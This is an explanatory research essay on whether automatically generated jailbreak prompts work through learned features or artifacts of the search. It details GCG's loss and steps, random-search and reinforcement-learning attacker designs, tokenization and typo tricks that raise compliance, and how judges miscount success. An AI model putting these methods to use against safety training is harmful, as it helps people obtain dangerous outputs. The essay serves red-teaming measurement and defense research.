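# Whether automatically generated adversarial prompts exploit real features or artifacts of generation

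## What adversarial prompts are and what "feature" and "artifact" mean

An adversarial prompt is text chosen to make a language model behave in a way its developers trained it to avoid. People write some by hand, and search algorithms and trained attacker models generate others. Many of the generated prompts look broken because they string together word fragments and punctuation, repeat one phrase over and over, or lack working grammar, yet they still succeed on some models. It is much less clear how much these odd features contribute to that success, and whether we can learn anything about what the model has learned from the ones that do.

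### Basic terms

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by picking one, appending it and repeating the process. A model trained only on next-token prediction will continue whatever text it receives, including harmful requests. Developers therefore add refusal training, which makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Text added to the prompt can still change the probability of a refusal.

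A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. Many jailbreaks are adversarial suffixes, strings appended to the request to prevent refusal. The best-known way to find one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 algorithm that swaps one token at a time, guided by gradients.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge, often another language model, counts as answered when the attack is used. For a single suffix, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, write it as the number of prompts on which the suffix produced a jailbroken response, divided by the number they tried. Universality is the share of unseen harmful requests on which one suffix works. Transfer is success on a model other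 than the one the attacker optimized against. (Ball and colleagues use "transfer" for both, and distinguish transfer within a model from transfer between models.)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Unreadable strings have higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

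### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a twenty-token suffix makes a chat model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Experimenters can delete or replace each token to test whether the effect depends on it. If deleting a token changes nothing, that token is an artifact of generation, left over from the search that produced the suffix.

If eight tokens survive the deletions, the model may respond to them because it learned a pattern that helped it predict text or follow instructions, and the attacker is now misusing that pattern. Or the tokens may exploit an arbitrary weakness, disturbing the model's computation without corresponding to anything useful in its training. Deletion experiments can't distinguish these cases, because tokens that exploit an arbitrary weakness can also be indispensable to the attack. An unreadable prompt can still work in an understandable way,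 since its whole effect may come from one ordinary word among tokens that do nothing.

### Features in image classifiers

The question of whether adversarial inputs exploit learned patterns or arbitrary weaknesses comes from research on images. In that research, an adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers had mostly treated such images as aberrations caused by the input's high dimension or by statistical accidents in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they respond to patterns that really predict the label.

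Their definitions assume two classes, with label y equal to +1 or −1, and images x drawn together with their labels from a distribution D. A feature f is any function from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. How furry an image looks would be one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over D. In words, the feature correlates with the true label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if the correlation survives an adversary:

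E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the adversary may make to the image, and the infimum corresponds to the most damaging one. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse the label it indicates. Standard training only minimizes classification error, so it doesn't favour fur over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well.

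The main evidence is an experiment with images that look mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a target class for it. They perturbed the image slightly so that a standard classifier output the target, then relabelled it as the target, so a person would see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It reached 63.3% accuracy when the target classes were random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule (every dog becomes a cat, and so on). Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

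The result under the fixed rule is more informative, although the number is lower. Under this rule, everything visibly dog-like in the training images is paired with the label "cat", so a classifier that learned only the visible content would get real dogs wrong. Anything the new classifier learned about real cats must have come from the perturbations, and it could not have learned this from noise peculiar to the old classifier.

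The same idea gives an explanation of transfer. Models trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips those features in one model flips them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, and adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from those images.

Other researchers soon narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the random-target images contained faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy he examined. This doesn't affect the fixed-rule version, because its robust features point to the wrong label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more serious complication. He built perturbations that fooled one ResNet18 classifier but not ten others trained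 from different random starts. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained ResNet18 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from the standard method fooled the freshly trained one 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, the resulting classifier scored 2.5% on correctly labelled test images, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

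So one classifier can have both kinds of vulnerability, and Nakkiran writes that which kind turns up "depends on how you find them". The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they never meant to make, and explain that their point was that fixing the bugs would not be enough. For machine-made prompts, this means that a conclusion about those produced by one search algorithm may not hold for those produced by another.

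Researchers also dispute how "real" the useful non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then trained models on them in four ways, one supervised and three self-supervised (without labels). On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy obtained with raw images under all four methods, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work under one style of training.

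Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation that doesn't fit neatly on either side. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions representing them overlap. An adversary can then slightly activate many unrelated features whose overlaps add up to a large false activation of the target feature. On this view, the relabelling experiment succeeds because the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful circuits. The circuits are meaningful, but their combination is a by-product of how the network stores features. The evidence comes from toy models and ResNet18, and Gorton and Lewis say that no explanation of adversarial examples has won wide acceptance. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still uses the category of non-robust features and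 adds "adversarial bugs" for samples that do not directly use them.

These definitions don't apply exactly to language models. They require a correct label and a set of small permitted changes, but a harmful request has no correct label in the relevant sense, and a jailbreak suffix is a conspicuous addition. For prompts, "feature" has to be defined more loosely, as a pattern that the model has learned to use and that changes its output consistently. Some researchers have since claimed that jailbreak suffixes are features in roughly this sense.

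### Triggers that matched the training data

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) is an early link between the image debate and text. A universal trigger is a short token sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. The search for triggers, a forerunner of GCG, starts from a repeated filler word and replaces tokens using gradients averaged over many inputs. All the models predate refusal training, so the results concern errors and offensive text, not jailbreaks.

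The clearest case uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the "follows" pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues then ranked the words in the dataset by how strongly each is associated with each label, and "nobody" came first for contradiction. When they took words straight from the top of that ranking, without any search, the same model's accuracy on "follows" pairs fell below 4%. The trigger worked because the model had learned a real regularity in its training data.

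That regularity was worth learning within SNLI because it predicts the label there, but it is a poor guide to whether one English sentence contradicts another. Wallace and colleagues call such regularities dataset "artifacts". The word fits how the dataset was made, but the regularities function as features for the model.

The pattern was weaker on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph and the trigger is meant to make it choose a false answer. Some trigger tokens made sense: "because" is the word most associated with the text before answers to "why" questions. Others had no such link, and triggers built from strongly associated words did little better than inserting the false answer alone. When every question was cut down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions, so the model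 was largely matching the type of answer to the question word. This explained more of the triggers' success than word associations did. With GPT-2, a general text generator, there was no readable explanation. A nonsensical six-token trigger found on the 117-million-parameter version produced explicitly racist text in 63% of that version's samples and 58% of the 345-million-parameter version's, so a trigger can evidently transfer between models even when nobody can say what it means.

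### Three meanings of "artifact"

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, places artifacts in a third category beside signal and noise. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light was, but it comes from the lens, not the scene. Whether it counts as an artifact depends on what the picture is for, since a film director may want the flare. For automatically generated prompts, "artifact" has at least three uses, and each depends on a different comparison.

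"Artifact" can mean leftover text. Search algorithms usually fix the length of a prompt in advance and must fill every slot. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied harmless machine-made prompts, mainly on the older open model Pythia-6.9B, and found prunable tokens, which they could delete without changing the output. They attribute these to the fixed length. Filler tokens, by contrast, can't be deleted without changing the output, but many unrelated tokens can replace them.

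"Artifact" can mean a false positive in measurement. Ball and colleagues note that Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, fails to refuse some harmful questions even without a suffix. Any suffix tested on those questions will be credited with a success it did not cause. This error can occur even when nothing is wrong with the text of the prompt.

Finally, "artifact" can mean a quirk of one model, a real and repeatable effect that disappears in other models. Nakkiran's perturbations are an extreme case. They succeed 98.6% of the time, which rules out measurement error, but almost none of the effect transfers to a second network with the same architecture and training data.

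A prompt can be an artifact in one of these senses and not in another, and so can a single token. Removing any token from the SQuAD triggers lowered their success on the model that Wallace and colleagues had optimized against, so no token was leftover text on that model. On a second model, which used a different word representation, removing some tokens from the "why" trigger raised its success from 49.7% to 72.9%. Those tokens are therefore relevant to securing the first model, but not to learning what language models have in common.

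## How the search procedure shapes the text it produces

Knowing how an algorithm builds its prompts makes it possible to predict many of their odd features before testing the target model. A feature that the algorithm would produce regardless of the target model is weak evidence about that model. GCG is the natural starting point because many later methods modify it. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, refers to more than 30 such methods.

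### How GCG works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which requires access to the model's weights. The attacker adds a fixed number of tokens after the unchanged request and adjusts them to make a particular opening of the response more likely. This opening agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is a poem about rain" for the harmless request "write a poem about rain".

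Let x₁:ₙ be the whole input of n tokens, including the suffix, and let x* be the H tokens of the desired opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

L(x₁:ₙ) = −log p(x*ₙ₊₁:ₙ₊H | x₁:ₙ)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the loss is a sum with one term per token of the opening. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to produce the opening.

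Tokens come from a fixed list, so the algorithm can't improve a suffix by small continuous adjustments, as an attacker can with the pixels of an image. GCG gets around this in four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss for every slot in the suffix, treating the choice of token as if it could vary continuously. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any given token replaced the current one.
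2. It uses the estimates to shortlist promising replacements for each slot.
3. It draws candidates at random from the shortlists, each differing from the current suffix in one token, and runs the model on them to get their actual losses.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again.

To find one suffix for many requests, GCG sums the gradients and losses over several of them. It adds a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones.

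A search returns a small and skewed sample of the strings that would work, and the choice of search method matters a great deal even when the model and the loss stay the same. Zou and colleagues used four methods to make Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, output exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of them. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that considers swaps in only one slot per step, succeeded on 25%, and two methods based on continuous optimization succeeded on none. All four had the same number of tokens to work with, so the other methods could also have produced the inputs GCG found.

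Optimized strings still work on some recent open-weight models, including OpenAI's safety classifier GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, although *Claudini* did not attack any flagship model of 2026.

### A token for every slot

GCG can swap tokens but can't delete them, and its loss doesn't favour shorter suffixes. It can therefore leave in tokens that could be pruned, like those in Rakotonirina and colleagues' harmless prompts. *Mask-GCG* (2025) reports that jailbreak suffixes can be shortened by about 7.5% without becoming less successful.

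The published pseudocode suggests another source of useless tokens. GCG adopts the best candidate in each batch without checking that it has a lower loss than the suffix it replaces. If every candidate is worse, GCG still adopts the best of them, so a token can enter the suffix even though it raised the loss.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used random search, a simpler method that needs no gradients. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the change only if the model becomes more likely to begin its response with a chosen word, usually "Sure". Because it accepts or rejects these tokens together, it can keep a useless token alongside a useful one.

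Lengthening the suffix can make an attack less successful. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested different suffix lengths on Gemma-7B, an open Google model, using random search with a hand-written prompt template and a limited number of search steps at each length. As the suffix got longer, the attack success rate and the log-probability of "Sure" both rose and then fell.

The researchers give two reasons why longer suffixes succeeded less often. A longer suffix gives the search more tokens to adjust, so in principle it should reach a better score, but the search had more trouble finding good combinations. Very long suffixes also often made the model agree to answer an unrelated request instead of the attacker's. These suffixes had the lowest success rate in the experiment, even though their log-probability for "Sure" was not the lowest.

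Zou and colleagues saw a related failure when they joined three GCG suffixes into one. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 asked for clarification more often, and the success rate fell from 29.1% with a single suffix to 24.2%.

Success does not always rise and then fall with length. In *LARGO* (2025), which attacked Llama-2-7B with a different optimization procedure, success kept rising up to the greatest length tried. Both the model and the procedure differ from those in the Gemma experiment, so the comparison can't show which is responsible. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) gives more direct evidence that length depends on the procedure, because it compared many attacks on the same six models. Among attacks that use feedback from the target, those that add a fixed number of tokens had the shortest prompts. Several that start from jailbreaks written by people averaged over 300 tokens, while the bare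 questions averaged about 15. The length of such prompts is not evidence that the models are particularly vulnerable to long text.

### Leftovers from the starting text

GCG usually starts with the same punctuation mark as a placeholder in every slot. A slot keeps its placeholder if no winning candidate changes it, which is most likely when the search is short or covers only a few slots. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) optimizes a single token to save time, and its printed example still ends in a row of what look like the starting marks. The row might also help the attack. Restarting the search from a different placeholder would show whether the marks come back.

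The search sometimes starts from meaningful text. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied a harmless form of jailbreaking in which an attacker tries to make a model say the word "purple" despite defences meant to stop it. GCG struggled against some hardened models. For versions of Llama-2-chat, the researchers started it from phrases they had found by hand, including a plain instruction to say the word. If the final suffix contains a readable instruction of this kind, it may simply be left over from the starting text.

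The text a search starts from also complicates comparisons between suffixes. Andriushchenko and colleagues often started a search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. Two suffixes for different requests may then share tokens because one was the starting point for the other. Shared tokens are good evidence of a common weakness only if the searches started independently.

### No preference for readable text

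The loss includes the probability of the opening given the suffix, but not the probability of the suffix itself. A readable suffix and an unreadable one therefore get the same score if they make the opening equally likely. Llama-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁹⁰ possible twenty-token suffixes, and hardly any of them are English. We should therefore expect the search to produce unreadable suffixes by default.

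*Claudini* includes a harmless example of a search missing a readable solution. The task was to find a short string that makes a model output a random sequence of tokens. When the string can be longer than the sequence, an instruction to repeat the sequence works, but only one of the AI agents, GPT-5.5, found this strategy. An unreadable result therefore doesn't show that the attack needed unreadable text.

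Some GCG suffixes contain readable fragments. Zou and colleagues describe one with an instruction to restate the first sentence and include the word "Sure", which is close to what the loss measures. The search started from arbitrary text and nothing in it favored English, so this fragment probably stayed because it lowered the loss. It also looks more like a feature than an arbitrary weakness, since the model has learned to follow instructions. However, they didn't report testing the fragment by itself, and they note that other suffixes had much less structure. They had the impression that readable structure became more common when they optimized over several requests and models at once.

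### Tokens that change when someone types them

GCG edits a list of token numbers, but users of a public chatbot submit text. To use the suffix there, an attacker must convert the tokens into text, which the chatbot's tokenizer then splits into tokens again. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the new tokens may differ from the original list. For example, if a search puts "pur" and "ple" in neighbouring slots, the text reads "purple". A tokenizer may turn that into a single token, in which case the model receives an input that the search never scored.

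Models sometimes respond differently to the same text when it is split into different tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) uses this to attack Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, changing how a request is split without changing any characters. A suffix that works only as the exact token list the search produced has a real effect on the model, but ordinary users can't enter that list by typing. Researchers can check for this by converting the suffix to text and back to tokens before they measure its success.

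### An agreeable opening without an answer

Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative opening that repeats the request, hoping that a model that began this way would go on to answer it. This target was a compromise. A harmful request has many possible answers, so targeting one complete answer would be too narrow. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, because a suffix could produce "Sure" by instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

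*EnJa* (2024) describes a "regret phenomenon" in which a model under a GCG attack sometimes starts to comply and then corrects itself. The suffix has produced the compliant opening that the loss measures, but the attacker has no answer. A judge that checks only the first words would count this as a success and overstate the attack's effect.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where the loss is low but the model refuses from the start. *AmpleGCG* (2024) found such cases on Llama-2-7B-Chat and traced them to the first token of the opening. Suppose the opening has ten tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99. The average loss per token is about 0.31, the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.73. A model that always picks its most likely token would produce the entire opening if each token had a probability of 0.73. But when the first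 token has a probability of only 0.05, the model would almost certainly begin with something else, typically a refusal, so the high probabilities of the later tokens would not matter.

*AmpleGCG* also found many successful suffixes with higher losses, which GCG had passed over. In *Don't Say No* (2024), which sampled suffixes throughout a GCG run, the most successful suffix was again not the one with the lowest loss. Low-loss suffixes succeeded more often in *AmpleGCG*, so the loss is informative, but it doesn't reliably predict whether any single suffix will succeed. *Snare* (2026) reports an extreme case with a defence called TrapSuffix. As the researchers lengthened the GCG runs, the loss kept falling slowly, but the success rate stayed at 0.0%.

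A search can also overfit to the requests or models it trains on. In *Claudini*, an existing GCG variant reached a loss of 0.02 on the one harmful request it used for optimization against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, but on 40 unseen requests its loss was 0.91 and its success rate was 48%. The best method that the agents designed had a higher loss on the training request (0.13), but a much lower loss (0.23) and a higher success rate (80%) on the unseen ones. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern across models: in the second half of a long run, the loss kept falling slightly while success on models outside the search declined. Some tokens in a heavily optimized suffix probably reflect one request's wording or one model's quirks.

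Using more requests reduces this problem but creates another. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, point out that GCG methods usually average the loss over requests, which can favour those that are easy to jailbreak. A suffix can lower the average loss by making an already likely opening even more likely, without jailbreaking the hard requests. An overall success rate would hide this, so researchers need to check the results for each request.

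### Attacker models have habits of their own

Attackers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the prompts. This attacker model writes a prompt, receives a numerical reward based on how the target responds, and becomes more likely to write prompts that earn high rewards. Because it has already been trained on ordinary text, its prompts are usually fluent from the start. Their wording reflects both what the attacker model tends to write and what works on the target.

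Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, state their objective in a form that makes the contrast with GCG easy to see. An attacker model p_θ writes a prompt x to make a target model p_m, mostly Llama-3.1 8B, produce a response y. Training maximizes

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ H(p_θ) − β₂ H(p_θ, p_m)

The first term, the log-probability of the desired response, is the only one with a counterpart in GCG. The entropy H(p_θ) is larger when the attacker's prompts are more varied. The cross-entropy H(p_θ, p_m) is large when the target model assigns the prompts low probability, so subtracting it favours fluent text. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency count.

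Training has three stages. Li and colleagues first collect ordinary prompts and the target's responses, and train the attacker to predict the prompt from the response. They then have it write several prompts for each desired response and train it to prefer those that make the response more likely. At this stage, some attackers relied on a single strategy. To make the target produce "over the lazy dog", they would write "repeat after me" followed by the phrase. "The quick brown fox jumps" would also work, because the target tends to continue the familiar sentence, but once one strategy works reliably, this stage of training does little to encourage others. The last stage therefore penalizes strategies from earlier rounds, and the attacker then used different ones, such as opening with a list of topics or a summary. The target stayed the same, so the prompts changed because the reward did.

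The reward can also account for how readable the prompts are. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained an attacker to talk a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into using tools, such as email, in ways it would normally refuse. The reward was

R = (R_success + R_shape) · P_quit · P_refusal · P_gibberish

R_success is 1 if the target carries out the forbidden action. R_shape is a judge model's score for how coherent the attacker's strategy is. The three P factors reduce the reward when the target ends the conversation, when it refuses, and when the attacker's text is repetitive or otherwise looks like gibberish. Because these factors multiply the rest of the reward, even a successful attack gets a lower reward if its text looks like gibberish.

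Nellessen and Kachman found that the attacks tended to converge on short, instruction-like prompts instead of long persuasion, which they present as human-interpretable strategies. Their interpretability is weak evidence about Qwen, because the reward favoured coherent text and penalized gibberish. Their brevity is more interesting because no term in the reward directly favours it, though the attacker model's own tendencies could also explain it.

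Rewards can produce odd text as well as tidy text. *GenBreak* (2025) trained an attacker against image generators. After long training, the attacker began to abuse punctuation because this raised its diversity score. The gibberish detector meant to keep the prompts readable didn't catch this, so the researchers had to add a separate rule for symbols. Anyone who saw only the finished prompts might have mistaken the punctuation for evidence that image generators were sensitive to it.

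Other parts of the training setup also affect the prompts. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) reports less varied attacks when the attacker skipped a warm-up stage before reinforcement learning. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) instructs its attacker to turn a simple harmful prompt into a "more complex" one, so elaborate prompts from this attacker are not evidence that the target is vulnerable to complexity.

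The table pairs each of these design choices with the trace it can be expected to leave and a test that could detect it.

| Procedure | Expected trace | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of slots | Tokens that do nothing | Delete each token and compare the outputs |
| Placeholder or reused starting text | Rows of one symbol; phrases shared between suffixes | Restart from unrelated text and see whether they return |
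| No fluency term in the loss | Unreadable text with high perplexity | Repeat the search with a fluency term and compare success |
| Search over token numbers | An effect that disappears when someone types the suffix | Convert the tokens to text and back, then measure again |
| Affirmative opening as the target | Agreement followed by a correction or an unrelated answer | Judge the whole response against the original request |
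| Long optimization on one request or model | Tokens that fit that request or model alone | Measure success on unseen requests and other models |
| Loss averaged over requests | Success concentrated on easy requests | Report results for each request |
| Attacker model trained on a reward | Fluent text, one recurring trick, or text that exploits a reward term | Change the base model or one reward term and compare the prompts |
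| Attacker model given written instructions | A style that matches the instructions | Reword the instructions and compare the prompts |

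## Whether the prompt has an effect at all

Researchers who test which tokens in an adversarial prompt matter assume that the prompt as a whole has an effect. This needs checking, because a suffix can appear to work when it has no effect. The model might have answered the harmful request without it, the judge might have mistaken a useless response for an answer, or the researchers might have tried so many suffixes that one was bound to appear to work by chance.

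The effect of a suffix is the attack success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, measured on the same requests with the same judge and number of tries. One of these rates alone is not enough to calculate the effect.

### Baselines and control suffixes

The most basic control is the request with no suffix. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks, including GCG, on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 34% of the requests according to a judge that graded the quality of the answers, but the unchanged requests succeeded 24% of the time. The difference is five requests out of 50 in a single run, which could be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the results on Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B, where the same judge counted no successes for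 the unchanged requests but 18% and 28% with GCG.

The baseline depends heavily on which requests researchers choose. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, in which Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31% of the supposedly harmful requests without any attack. Many of those requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured a much lower average success rate, 3.86%, when they sent unchanged AdvBench requests to ten models, including the newer Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

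Comparing an optimized suffix with no suffix doesn't show whether its particular tokens matter, because any suffix makes the input longer and most make it stranger. Control suffixes that nobody optimized for attack help to separate these effects. GCG usually starts from repeated punctuation, so using that as a control isolates what the search added. Random tokens, which are about as unreadable as a GCG suffix, test the effect of strangeness, and ordinary prose of equal length tests whether length alone is enough. If the optimized suffix does no better than these controls, its particular tokens don't explain its success.

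Control suffixes can themselves affect the model, though. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random characters to harmless requests and sent them to a version of Zephyr 7B trained to resist GCG suffixes. The model refused more of the requests as the strings got longer, until the refusal rate levelled off at about 25 characters. On a model like this, an optimized suffix could outperform random ones merely by not looking like an attack, so researchers also need the no-suffix control.

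### Asking the same question again

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Researchers often count a request as answered if any of several responses passes the judge. An attack with more tries then gets a higher success rate even if its prompts have no effect. If each response independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 400.

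Huang and colleagues reported that varying a model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this method drew 392 responses per request, while GCG drew one. When they repeated the work on two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings. Only the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness.

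The average success rate can stay the same even when successes are spread very differently across requests. Suppose a model always answers one request in ten and never answers the other nine. Its success rate is 10% whether it gets one try or 49 at each request. If it instead has a 10% chance of answering each request on each try, its success rate for one try is still 10%, but with 49 independent tries it would answer about 99.4% of the requests at least once.

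An attack that gets many tries is therefore fairly compared with the unchanged request given the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this control on Chu and colleagues' requests, using more randomness than usual. For 83% of the requests, Llama 2 7B Chat gave at least one apparent success in 50 tries. The best attack in the original comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, had scored 88%. The two figures come from different judges, and many of the requests were harmless, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

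Nguyen and colleagues avoided the second problem by using AdvBench. Llama 2-7B-Chat answered none of their 50 unchanged requests in one try. With 100 tries per request at the default setting of a common program for running models, it produced at least one success for half of them, according to the graded judge. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, using informal criteria.

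Repeated sampling can't explain why a suffix works on the first try for most requests the model otherwise refuses. Success rates for a single response are lower than rates over many attempts, but they are better evidence that the suffix has an effect.

### Random changes to the prompt

Random edits are a stronger control than repeated sampling because they alter the text without any search. Vega and colleagues made 25 random variants of each of 450 requests and tested them on 17 models. Some variants had random characters added at the end, about 5% of the request's length. Others had about 5% of their characters deleted at random, which left the request readable but full of typos.

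In the main experiments, the models always picked their most likely next token, so an unchanged request gets the same response every time. Any difference between responses must therefore come from the edits. The table gives the share of requests that five of the models answered. The last column is from a separate run in which the model drew 25 responses to the same request with ordinary randomness.

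| Model | Unchanged, one response | 25 random suffixes | 25 random deletions | Unchanged, 25 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 15.1% | 18.9% | 29.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.6% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.0% | 16.9% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 22.9% | 38.0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 65.3% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 89.3% |

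Random suffixes increased compliance, but for every model in the table they helped less than asking the unchanged question 25 times. When Vega and colleagues combined random suffixes with random sampling, these models complied with fewer requests than with sampling alone. Nothing in these results suggests that adding a meaningless string to the end of a request is enough to disable refusal on the Llama and Phi models. However, these strings consisted of characters rather than tokens and were much shorter than a typical GCG suffix, though doubling their length made little difference.

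Deleting characters got more requests answered than resampling did on four of the five models, even under a stricter rule that required the judge to accept at least two of the 25 responses instead of one. Vega and colleagues suggest that typos split the request into unfamiliar tokens, so it keeps its meaning but no longer resembles the examples used in refusal training. The same edits had a smaller effect on GPT-4o in November 2024. It answered 34.9% of the unchanged requests. Random suffixes raised that rate by 3.8 percentage points, and deletions raised it by 9.3.

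Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused a request, then complied with one of 25 versions that each had one random character changed. The model wasn't sampling at random, so the change in the text must have caused the change in the response. The request was probably already close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, where many small changes could have the same effect, so this result doesn't show that the character meant something to the model. A machine-made suffix can have a real effect for the same reason. Testing how many random strings do equally well on the same request would help show whether it does.

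### How judges count success

All these rates depend on how responses are judged. The oldest method, keyword matching, searches the response for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. If someone asks for a bread recipe and the model replies that baking is a rewarding hobby, keyword matching would count this as an answer. A model judge reads the request and the response and decides whether the response complies. Graded scoring also rates how good the answer is.

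The best-known graded method comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model reads the response, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The remark about baking would score close to 0, as would a fluent answer to some other question, which very long suffixes sometimes produce.

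To test their method, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses from four models and used the median rating as the correct one. Keyword matching overestimated success by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. Keyword matching also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, compared with 0.846 for StrongREJECT. The test somewhat favours StrongREJECT because the raters judged how useful an answer would be to an attacker, which is what StrongREJECT was built to measure. But HarmBench, a classifier from a different group, also came close to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.013.

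Souly and colleagues graded 37 published jailbreaks on 313 requests. On GPT-4o, only two had an average score above 0.5, and both used a language model to rewrite the request. GCG suffixes were effective against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. The researchers also tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

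The answers are poor partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that had no refusals to overcome, and on GPT-4o with harmless multiple-choice questions. In both cases, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

A low grade for an answer doesn't prove that the prompt had no effect, because the prompt may have prevented a refusal and also damaged the answer. Someone assessing the danger of an attack can count a useless answer as a failure, but someone studying what the tokens do inside the model still has to explain the missing refusal, provided that the model refuses the same request without the suffix. Researchers need to report refusal and answer quality separately to serve both purposes.

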